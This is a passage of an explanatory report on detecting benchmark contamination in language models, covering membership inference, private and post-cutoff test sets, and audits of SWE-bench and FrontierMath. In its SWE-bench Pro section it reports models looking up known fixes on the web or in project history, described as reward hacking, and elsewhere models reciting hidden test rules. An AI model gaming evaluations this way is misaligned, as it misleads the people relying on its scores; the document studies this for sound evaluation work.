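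Researchers usually judge such a method by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

To measure the AUC, researchers need some texts they know the model saw and some they know it didn't. An easy way to get them is to take texts from before and after the training cutoff, but the newer texts mention new people and events, which makes them harder to predict even for a model that never saw the older ones. A membership inference method may then appear to detect training data when it has only detected the date. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Duan and others that traced several reported successes to this mistake. The study also found that membership inference barely beat chance on models trained on the Pile,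 a large public text collection.

Arunkumar and colleagues found similar problems in documents from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. They could check the answers for one model, OLMo-2, because its main training corpus is searchable. For each document, they searched the corpus for 14-word runs that no earlier committee document contained. They found such runs for 68 percent of the documents released up to 2021 and for none of those released from 2023.

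The kind of document mattered too. Nearly all of the committee's short statements up to 2022 were in the corpus (183 of 189), but only 69 of 183 sets of minutes were. Min-K% separated statements from minutes with an AUC of 0.83, so it would have seemed good at detecting training data on a mixed collection. When Arunkumar and colleagues compared only documents of the same kind from the same year, its AUC fell to 0.54, which they could not distinguish from guessing. Their labels are imperfect because a statement may be in the corpus only because a newspaper quoted it, which could lower the AUC somewhat.

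Random assignment removes the problem altogether. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, used models with 8 billion parameters whose makers had inserted randomly chosen test items into the training data, some once and others up to 256 times. Seen and unseen items therefore did not differ systematically in date, style or difficulty. These are the AUCs for Min-K%:

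| Benchmark | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 0.522 | 0.661 | 0.982 |
| MMLU | 0.549 | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| PopQA (facts) | 0.555 | 0.724 | 0.997 |

Min-K% does detect memorized text when the comparison is fair, but only if the training data contains many copies of that text. A cleverer formula is unlikely to help much with a single copy. Johnny Wei and colleagues also compared the model with a second one trained in the same way but without the inserted items. No outside auditor would have that second model, and even with it the AUC for one copy was only between 0.529 and 0.560. They propose that developers deliberately insert some test items to calibrate these detectors.

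### How many items an audit needs

A signal too weak to classify one question may still show up across a whole benchmark. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out roughly how many questions an auditor needs. Let α be the share of questions the model has seen, and e the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the leak, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs about

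m = (2.486 / (α × e))² questions

If scores follow a normal distribution, the AUC of 0.549 for MMLU questions seen once corresponds to an e of about 0.17. The auditor needs about 214 questions if the model has seen all of them once, but more than 21,000 if it has seen only a tenth of them, because the formula squares α, the share seen. With 500 questions, the auditor could expect to detect the leak only if the model had seen at least about 65 percent of them. For questions seen 16 times, e is about 1.04, and the smallest share the auditor could expect to detect with 500 questions is about 11 percent.

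The formula is only a rough guide. In Shihab and colleagues' trials, it gave the wrong number of questions in all nine cases that passed their validity checks, and simulating the planned test worked better. Their main recommendation, that auditors report how small a leak their test could have found, is still sound, because a report of "no evidence of contamination" means little without that information.

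A negative result can also be misleading because these methods measure how well a model predicts particular words, and a model can learn an answer from different wording. When Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on items from the SQuAD reading test, exact copies left the strongest trace and paraphrases left a weaker one. A benchmark could therefore pass this kind of test even if the training data contained a reworded version of every item.

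### The order of the questions

In 2024 Oren and colleagues proposed a test based on the order in which a benchmark's makers published its questions. It needs no canary and no unseen texts for comparison. If the published order is random, a model that never saw the file should not tend to assign it a higher probability than other orders, but a model trained on the file may have learned which question follows which.

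In its simplest form, the evaluator joins the questions in their published order and adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens. They then shuffle the questions and calculate the total again, many times. If s of N shuffled versions score at least as high as the published one,

p = (1 + s) / (1 + N)

If none of 99 shuffles beats the published order, p is 0.01. The published order serves as an unplanted canary, and the shuffled orders serve as the random strings. Even ten questions can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

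This avoids the date problem because every version contains the same questions. Johnny Wei and colleagues describe the result as proof that a test set was in the training data, since it relies on real randomness rather than a guess about what unseen text looks like. The proof depends on the published order being random. If the makers sorted the questions by topic or difficulty, a model might assign that order a higher probability without having seen it.

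The test can also miss a leak. Developers often shuffle question-and-answer data before the later stages of training, which destroys the original order but keeps the answers. Crawlers may also have collected the questions one at a time from different websites. As with exposure, the evaluator needs access to the model's probabilities.

### How often detectors are right

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three other methods in cases where they knew what the training data contained. Across 25 models, the methods were correct in 201 of 335 cases, or 60 percent.

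Like Shihab's approach, LLM Dataset Inference combines weak signals from many texts. It calculates several membership scores, including a version of Min-K%, for the suspect texts and for texts the model is known not to have seen, then tests whether the two groups differ. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates artificial texts for auditors who have no unseen ones. CoDeC shows the model another item from the same benchmark before each question. An example usually helps with unfamiliar material, so CoDeC treats frequent drops in the model's confidence as a sign that the model already knew the benchmark.

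Added up by method, the results show how many verdicts were right:

| Method | Pythia models, parts of the Pile | OLMo 2, three benchmarks | Medical models | Polish models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 18 of 28 | 47 of 66 | 105 of 144 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | – | – | 25 of 47 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 11 of 28 | 35 of 66 | 71 of 144 |

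Some of these numbers make the methods look better than they are. CoDeC was right in half of the Pythia cases because it classified every set of texts as training data, and half of them were. In the OLMo 2 cases, the models had trained on only one of the six sets of questions. An auditor who always answered "not seen" would have been right 15 times out of 18, more often than LLM Dataset Inference or CoDeC.

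LLM Dataset Inference did well on the Pile, where the seen and unseen texts came from the same sources. On OLMo 2, it wrongly identified questions from MMLU and from DROP, a reading test, as part of the models' training data. Zarzecki and colleagues had compared each benchmark's training questions with its test questions, and they suggest that the two sets differed in difficulty or style. The method responds to any difference between the two groups, which is the same flaw as the date problem in Min-K%.

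Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed mainly because it had too little text. With 2,000 samples from each source, the artificial texts were so unlike real ones that a simple classifier could usually tell them apart. When the generators were trained on nearly all of the available text, correct verdicts on the Pile rose from 12 to 23 of 32, but benchmarks rarely contain that much text. Zarzecki and colleagues used default settings, and careful tuning might improve all three methods. For now, they consider openness about training data the most reliable evidence and statistical tests a supplement.

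### Making models recite the fixes in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI took a more direct approach in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified by having one model try to extract the answers from others. For each task, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, its description, the original human fix and the hidden tests. It had up to 15 turns, during which it could change its questions and instructions and write the opening words of the other model's reply.

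After each turn, another model judged how much new detail about the task had appeared and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5 had the answer and might have revealed it, a second judge checked the strong cases for leaked hints. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

The Gemini example is the most convincing. Given only the identifier of a Django task, Gemini reproduced the fix to the rule for valid usernames, including the exact change to the pattern and the line numbers. It had seen the answer, whether in the benchmark or in Django's public history. GPT-5.2 was given a hint, part of a task description about avoiding a database query when there is no username. It produced the exact condition in the original fix, which also covers a missing password, a case that was not in the hint.

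The Claude example is weaker evidence than OpenAI suggests. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word from Astropy, a library for astronomers, but the human fix deleted those lines. They were therefore in the public code before the fix, and a model taking the test receives that code anyway. GPT-5's question had also revealed that the fix stopped an automatic conversion. The answer proves that Claude had seen Astropy's old code, but doesn't prove that it had seen the fix.

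OpenAI could have strengthened the audit by having GPT-5 question the models in the same way about fixes written after their training cutoffs. This control would have shown how often a good guess looks like strong contamination. The exact line numbers in Gemini's answer would still be very hard to explain as a guess.

### Impossible tasks and flawed tests

The audit also examined the benchmark's hidden tests. OpenAI's o3 model had attempted every problem 64 times, and the company selected the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 82, or 59.4 percent. These 82 alone make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The 59.4 percent rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed.

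In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the description, so a programmer who chose another name would fail. In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for work that wasn't in the description. In one such problem, the tests covered three faults in a mathematics library, but the description covered only one. Another 5.1 percent had other flaws.

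These flaws lower the score of an honest solver, but they also make contamination easier to detect. An arbitrary name in a hidden test works much like a canary, since a model that has never seen the original fix will rarely choose it. This is why GPT-5.2's knowledge of "edit_only" was suspicious, and why OpenAI paid attention when the model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. However, such names are far easier to guess than a GUID. OpenAI acknowledges that some models might create "get_annotation" unprompted, and it published the reasoning behind only one of the 31 solutions.

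### Seen items and inflated scores

OpenAI proved that some of the fixes were in the models' training data, but it did not estimate how much this raised the models' scores or publish the number of tasks on which each model showed strong contamination. It reported evidence that models are more likely to solve problems that were in their training data, because that data includes details the task descriptions leave out. However, it gave no success rates for problems inside and outside the training data.

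The 31 nearly impossible tasks are not enough to estimate how much recall raised GPT-5.2's score. They make up 6.2 percent of the benchmark, so if the model solved all of them by recall, they added 6.2 points. The true effect of recall could be smaller, because some of those solutions may have been good guesses, or larger, because the model may also have recalled fixes for tasks with sound tests, where a correct solution would not look suspicious.

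The best published score was 80.9 percent. We can use the equation from the beginning of the report to estimate how much a leak could have raised it. If the model had memorized a tenth of the tasks and solved all of those, its accuracy on the rest would be (0.809 − 0.1)/0.9, or 79 percent, and the leak would hardly matter. If it had memorized half the tasks, its accuracy on the rest would be 62 percent. A handful of recited fixes could turn up in either case, so finding them doesn't show how much the leak raised the score.

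OpenAI had good reason to stop reporting the benchmark even without this number, since flawed tests and leaked answers distort the score in opposite directions and nobody knows by how much. It now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases. To estimate the inflation, an evaluator needs tasks of the same kind and difficulty that the model hasn't seen. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) compared how well models identified the files that needed changing in benchmark tasks and in matched controls. The models did better on the benchmark tasks in every main comparison, but the differences were too uncertain to rule out chance, and the design could not show whether training data had caused them.

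## Privately written and matched test sets

One way to get comparable questions that a model has never seen is to write new ones and keep them private. This produces a held-out test, one whose items stayed out of the training data.

### How to build a held-out test

The questions have to be new. A question copied from a website may already be in the training data, and so may one written by a language model, because models can reproduce text they have memorized.

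The makers then restrict access. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, publishes a leaderboard and a few sample questions but keeps its test set private. As a result, outsiders can't rerun the test or check it for mistakes.

Many benchmarks have a public and a private part. If the makers write all the questions and then divide them at random, the two parts differ in difficulty only by chance, and a model that has seen neither should score about the same on both. For a benchmark that is already fully public, someone has to write a private counterpart and match its difficulty to the original.

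Private questions can leak too, so test makers need replacements. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, recommends holding some items back so that clean testing can continue.

### GSM1k, a private twin of GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k to match the school mathematics test GSM8K. They worked at Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. Their annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other annotators then solved each new problem without seeing its answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team dropped another 170 to make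 the answers about as large as GSM8K's, because models do worse with large numbers. The final test has 1,205 problems.

The team tested in several ways whether GSM1k matched GSM8K. Annotators who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8 percent of the time, when guessing would give 20 percent. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two old models trained only on text from before GSM8K existed, did about equally well on both tests. Such models are the right kind of control, but a weak one here, because they can solve so few of these problems that a difference in difficulty would hardly show.

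Some newer models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no drop. Models with large drops could still do some real mathematics. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

Hugh Zhang and colleagues then looked for signs that leaked questions had caused the drops. Models that gave the GSM8K test text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest (0.36). The Llemma models gave the text a high probability, and their public training data contained a few GSM8K problems, yet their scores barely dropped. One Mistral-based model had one of the largest drops but gave the text a fairly low probability. The team suggests that some developers had trained on similar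 problems, or had chosen whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K. But training on similar problems should also help with GSM1k, so it can explain a drop only if those problems resembled GSM8K more closely than GSM1k does.

The small drops among leading models don't prove that their training data was free of test problems. Hugh Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that these models had learned to reason well enough to solve new problems, whether or not they had seen the old ones. A model that solves 95 percent of new problems can gain at most 5 points from memorizing the whole old test.

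The team promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95 percent. Scale AI retired the leaderboard in January 2025, according to its *Math* page. The questions are now on the data-sharing site Hugging Face as Scale AI's *gsm1k*, so they can no longer serve as a private test for new models.

### How much of a gap is leakage?

Suppose a model answers 80 percent of 1,000 public questions correctly and 72 percent of 500 private ones. The gap is 8 points, but both scores depend partly on which questions happened to be in the test. The standard error of the gap is

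√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 500) = 0.0237

or about 2.4 points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 3 to 13 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation.

If a model scores 8 points lower on the private set than on the public one, the private questions may be harder. To check this, the evaluator can test a second model that has seen neither set. If the second model scores 5 points lower on the private set, leakage could explain only the other 3 points of the first model's drop.

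Those 3 points are very uncertain because the second model's gap also has error. If it scored 60 percent on the public questions and 55 on the private ones, and we treat the two models' errors as independent, the interval for the 3 points runs from about −4 to 10. Each set would need roughly 3,600 questions for the interval to exclude zero. Comparing the models question by question would reduce that number, because models tend to fail on the same questions. The subtraction also assumes that harder questions lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful if one model is much stronger.

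The equation from the beginning of the report turns a gap into an estimate of how much the model memorized. If the two sets are equally hard, the gap equals f × (p_m − p_g), where f is the share of public questions memorized, p_m the accuracy on those and p_g the accuracy on the rest. With p_m at 95 percent and p_g at 72 percent, an 8-point gap means the model memorized about 35 percent of the public questions. If 5 of the 8 points arise because the private questions are harder, p_g on the public questions is 77 percent and f falls to about 17 percent.

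A matched private test set can miss contamination if the leaked items teach a method that works on both sets. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of the MuSR mysteries, and it then did almost equally well on both halves. An evaluator who used the unseen half as the private set would have found no leak.

Without a matched test set, it is easy to overestimate the effect of a leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a test question and then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers, reproducing 80.1 percent of GSM8K this way. The paper's proposed "Anti-Hack score" counts every reproduced question as wrong, which cuts the model's GSM8K score from 91.2 to 17.2 percent.

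The 17.2 points come entirely from the 19.9 percent of questions that the model did not reproduce, so it got about 86 percent of those right, compared with 92 percent of the reproduced ones. The Anti-Hack score is therefore probably far below the model's real ability. The 86 percent isn't a reliable measure either, because the model may have seen those questions without being able to reproduce them.

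### Rewritten and freshly generated variants

Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones. Some researchers turn a mathematics problem into a small program that produces the same problem with different numbers for each test. Hugh Zhang and colleagues point out that these variants cover only a tiny part of the range of possible problems.

Lower scores on altered questions are hard to interpret. MaxxBench has 89 altered tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. Its makers changed the requirements or the starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8 to 68.0.

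The models may have memorized the original solutions, but the altered tasks may also be harder. The models may also be brittle, since a model can overlook an unusual requirement out of habit even if it has never seen the original task. The comparison can't separate these explanations because it included no model known to be unfamiliar with DeepSWE. DeepSWE is also a less obvious candidate for leakage than most coding benchmarks. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that DeepSWE's maker, Datacurve, criticizes rival benchmarks for taking tasks from public code, where models may already have seen the solutions.

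A variant of a test is more informative if a model that remembers the original answer will make a recognizable mistake. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes how Schaeffer and Räuker tried this on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In 23.3 percent of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 stated grading rules that appear only in the hidden tests. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, the model kept following the old rule. If the edit had only made the task harder, the model would have made all kinds of errors, not specifically the one that matches the hidden test.

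In the paper's own replication, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3. When the team prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts rose to 34 of 66 and 6 of 66. An automatic judge made these counts, and some of the rules may be good guesses. In one example, the model gave the vocal ranges that a hidden test required for a four-part harmony, but harmony textbooks also give such ranges.

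Other teams have programs write entirely new questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that generates problems in machine learning and finance. To check for contamination, the team asked three leading models to reconstruct parts of the items that they shouldn't have been able to infer. The models sometimes guessed correctly even on new problems, perhaps because the answer options followed a pattern. New problems can serve as a control for this kind of test because they show how often a model succeeds by guessing.

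### How using a test can leak it

To test a commercial model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers. Hugh Zhang and colleagues believed that developers don't normally train on such data, but they held back a few finished GSM1k problems in case they were wrong. If a later model does better on the problems they sent than on those they held back, the sent problems have probably leaked. However, with so few problems held back, this comparison can reveal only a large difference.

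Developers can also learn about a private test from their scores, even if the questions stay secret. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 72 percent, and runs all of them on a private test of 500 questions. The scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score almost 76 percent on average, nearly 4 points above its true accuracy. In practice, versions of the same model tend to miss the same questions, so the effect would be smaller. *Measuring what Matters* warns that a whole field can overfit a popular benchmark in this way, as researchers keep the techniques that happen to suit it. The holder of a private test can reduce the problem by limiting how often each developer may submit a model.

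Models that search the web can find the answers during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, using six medical benchmarks and mainly Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, the agent found pages containing the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. It got 97.5 percent of those right, compared with 84.4 percent when its searches found only web addresses related to benchmarks. If the two groups of questions were equally hard, the leaked answers added about 3 points to the score. The largest inflation the paper reports on any benchmark is about 4 percent.

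Keeping test questions off the web prevents models from looking up the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that models may search the web while attempting FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, because the problems aren't public and looking up papers is legitimate. But an agent that types a private question into a search engine discloses it to the company that runs the engine.

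### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified, to resist contamination. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe its 1,865 programming tasks, which come in separate sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Open to everyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Private, for later checks |
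| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from startups | Private, but with published scores |

The open-source projects all have copyleft licenses, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage companies from training on the code, but crawlers can still copy it. OpenAI found few cases of contamination among the public tasks, and in those cases no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

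Models did much worse on the commercial tasks. GPT-5 solved 41.8 percent of the public tasks and 15.7 percent of the commercial ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7 and 9.1 percent. Chance can account for only about 6 points of GPT-5's gap, but difficulty could account for much more, because the commercial set wasn't matched to the public one. Deng and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of company codebases. The gap also seems to depend on how the evaluators ran the models. OpenAI later reported that the leading public score eight months before its own audit was 23.3 percent, only 5.5 points above the best commercial score of 17.8. The 858 held-out tasks would make a better comparison because they mirror the public set, but Deng and colleagues reserved them for later and published no scores.

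In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Of these, researchers working with AI agents judged 200 broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. In many cases, the hidden tests required details that the instructions left out, and in others they checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

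A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70 percent, yet the best score had reached 80.3 percent. Lenient tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, explain part of the difference, but models were also looking up the answers.

Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, had an AI auditor read all 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts. By the auditor's count, the model had retrieved the known fix in 63 percent of its successes, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project's stored history. When Jain's team cut off both sources, the score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. The successes that used a retrieved fix made up about 55 percent of all tasks, so the 14-point drop suggests that the model could solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. Jain works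 for Cursor, which sells a coding tool and prefers its own private benchmark, but Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7 points, more than any other model.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report a similar result. An unnamed leading model copied the original fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. Engineers then spent 404 hours on repairs. The team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, leaving 642. Whenever an engineer corrected a task's instructions, a second engineer wrote a solution from the new text alone, and the team kept the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests. On the repaired set, without web access, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the tasks and the weakest system tested solved 87.2 percent.

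Dan and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't rule out memorization, because the fixes were public before developers trained the models. But the 27 tasks they examined with corrected instructions offer some evidence against it. Before the corrections, every system they tested had failed 18 of these tasks, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. A model that remembered the original fix could have supplied the missing detail and passed earlier, just as GPT-5.2 knew about "edit_only". These tasks are a small selection that models had failed, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the benchmark.

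### Who holds the private questions, and who pays

How far a private test can be trusted depends on who can see it. For example, the research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath with money from OpenAI, whose models it evaluates. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned the original 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI could see all the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions it would not receive. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model.

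Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about this. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most of them believed only Epoch would use their work. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one commenter argued that a written commitment would be better because breaking it would carry more legal risk. Even a developer that keeps such a promise can use the problems to choose between versions of a model, which is enough to inflate its score.

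Epoch AI's reserved problems make it possible to check whether OpenAI's access to the others gives its models an advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the main problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of those whose solutions it lacked. On the hardest problems, known as Tier 4, the model solved 25 percent of those OpenAI had and 55 percent of those OpenAI had never received. Neither difference was statistically significant.

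These results show no consistent sign that OpenAI's access helped, but they couldn't have revealed a moderate advantage. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the main problems but not the other 53, and with those sample sizes the interval around the 10-point gap runs from about −5 to 25. The main comparison also tests only whether having the solutions helped, because OpenAI had the text of all the main problems and could have worked out the answers itself.

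Secrecy can also allow mistakes to persist. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes an update in June 2026 that dealt with errors in 42 percent of the problems. Outsiders can check only the 12 problems that are now public. SWE-bench Pro's 858 held-out tasks mirror the public set and may well share its faults, but OpenAI's engineers could audit only the public tasks.

Epoch AI has tried a different way of raising money for *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a newer collection of unsolved problems. It sells access to the programs that check solutions, on the same terms for everyone and with no exclusive rights. Epoch still depends on money from its customers, some of which may be AI developers.

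## Questions newer than the training data and problems nobody had solved

A private test works only while everyone who has its questions keeps them secret. Questions written after a model's training ended don't need to be secret, and neither do problems that nobody has solved.

### The post-cutoff test

An evaluator dates every item, splits the items at the model's training cutoff and compares the model's accuracy on the older and newer items. If the model relied on leaked answers, its accuracy should fall at the cutoff and not at other dates.

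*LiveCodeBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark designed for this comparison. It takes problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces programming contests and records each problem's contest date. The score, pass@1, is the share of the model's programs that pass every test. GPT-4o's score on LeetCode problems fell starting with those from November 2023, its official cutoff at the time, and a DeepSeek model showed a similar fall. All the models' scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable. Solutions to LeetCode problems may have leaked more widely, or the newer LeetCode problems may have been harder.

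Chance can also produce a gap. Suppose a model solves half of about 200 problems on each side of its cutoff. The 95 percent interval around the difference extends about 10 points in each direction, so a plain comparison would usually miss a leak that raised the score by 5 points.

### What the cutoff date leaves uncertain

Developers publish a cutoff to tell users when a model's knowledge may be out of date, not to help evaluators separate seen from unseen questions. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give an example from GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023. When they asked it when President Biden had met President Xi that year, it identified no meeting. When they told it beforehand that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The governments had announced the meeting only on 8 November. Paleka and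 colleagues add that this doesn't prove the model was trained on later text, because in October newspapers were already discussing a November visit and the model could have guessed the day.

A model's knowledge can also stop well before the stated date. *Dated Data* (2024) introduced the term effective cutoff for the date up to which a model knows a particular source. To find it, researchers collect versions of the same documents from successive months and measure the model's perplexity on each. The month with the lowest relative perplexity is the effective cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applies this method to five further models. According to *Dated Data*, the mismatch arises because new collections of web pages contain a good deal of old text and because the programs that delete duplicates leave old versions of documents behind. Arunkumar and colleagues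 found that the Federal Reserve documents in OLMo-2's main training corpus stopped on 2 November 2022, about a year before the cutoff on the model card.

An error in the stated training cutoff puts some questions in the wrong group. If the real cutoff is later than the stated one, some questions in the "unseen" group have leaked. If it is earlier, some questions in the "seen" group have not leaked. Either error usually shrinks the score gap between the groups, which makes a real leak harder to detect.

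Asking a model what it knows is a poor way to find its training cutoff. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 reform of its administrative units. Most models that knew about the reform still answered plain questions according to the old units, so a tester would have wrongly concluded that their training ended before the reform. Telling a model to behave as if its cutoff were earlier doesn't work well either. *ViAdminShift* cites a 2025 study of this instruction in which models that did not reason before answering suppressed knowledge related to a later event in only about 19 percent of cases.

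A model's stated cutoff sometimes covers only pretraining, and later training stages can bring in newer text. Paleka and colleagues point out that user feedback collected after that cutoff can reveal a little about later events. The system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation, can also reveal later events. Anthropic reportedly used the system prompt in its chat service to tell Claude who had become president in January 2025, although the model's training data ended in November 2024.

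In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) built a system that proposes solutions to research problems and tested it on 277 papers published after 1 January 2026, allowing it to search only older literature. They describe this as a test of whether the system can infer a research direction before it appears. But they had trained one version of the system on 14,500 other papers from the same months, and had split the papers between training and testing at random rather than by date. That version may therefore have learned which ideas were popular in 2026. The version without this training is a fairer test, provided the underlying model's own training data ended before 2026.

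The safest test questions are those that arose after the model's release date, because its parameters cannot contain anything later. Paleka and colleagues recommend either using that date or leaving a gap of a few months after the stated training cutoff. Both options leave fewer questions to test, and the evaluator must still turn off web search and check the system prompt.

### New questions that are not new, or not equally hard

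A contest problem from after the cutoff may have the same solution as one from before it. Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data for about three-quarters of the CodeForces problems they checked, and a new contest problem can easily be another such duplicate. A model that solves it hasn't recalled the text but may have recalled the algorithm. The post-cutoff test detects an advantage on particular old items but can miss one that extends to new items of the same kind.

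Forecasting questions have a related weakness, because the date of the test can give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. An evaluator who reuses the question in 2025 because its outcome is known reveals that the answer is no, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published collection had this flaw.

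Difficulty can change too. Later programming contests are often harder, which lowers scores after the cutoff even if nothing has leaked. The comparison is even weaker if old and new items come from different sources. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand online discussions, compares Stack Exchange threads from 2008 to 2018 with Hacker News threads from early 2026. Models did no better on the older threads, but if the Hacker News threads were easier, that could have hidden an advantage from memorization. The paper acknowledges that the check can't rule out contamination.

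A model also has a legitimate reason to do better on questions from around its cutoff, because it knows more about that period than about later ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, measured this effect with forecasts. A model gives a probability P that an event will happen, and its loss is (P − Y)², where Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zhang and Stadie subtracted each model's loss from that of a crowd of human forecasters. They tested five leading models, using only questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no outcome could have leaked. When they split these questions by date, four of the five models still did significantly better on the older half, by as much as 0.061. A forecaster who always says 50 percent has a loss of 0.25. An auditor who saw the same difference between questions from before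 and after a cutoff would have reported contamination.

Zhang and Stadie also prove that more data from the same model can't solve the problem. Suppose the model's average loss on questions from before the cutoff is 0.10. Without the leak, that loss could have been anywhere from 0.10 to the maximum of 1, so the leak may have lowered it by anywhere from 0 to 0.90. Testing the model on more questions would give a more exact value for the 0.10 but would not narrow that range. The auditor needs information from outside the model's own scores.

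A small leak can matter a good deal. Suppose a model, without the leak, would have given a 40 percent chance to an event that did happen, for a squared-error loss of 0.36. If a faint memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70 percent, the loss falls to 0.09, and the model gets three-quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer. On programming problems the gain is only proportional to the leak, but it is also largest where the model is weakest. If a model recalls a stored solution 30 percent of the time and otherwise attempts the problem unaided, its success rate rises from 20 to 44 percent on a hard problem, but only from 90 to 93 percent on an easy one.

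### A flat line can hide a leak

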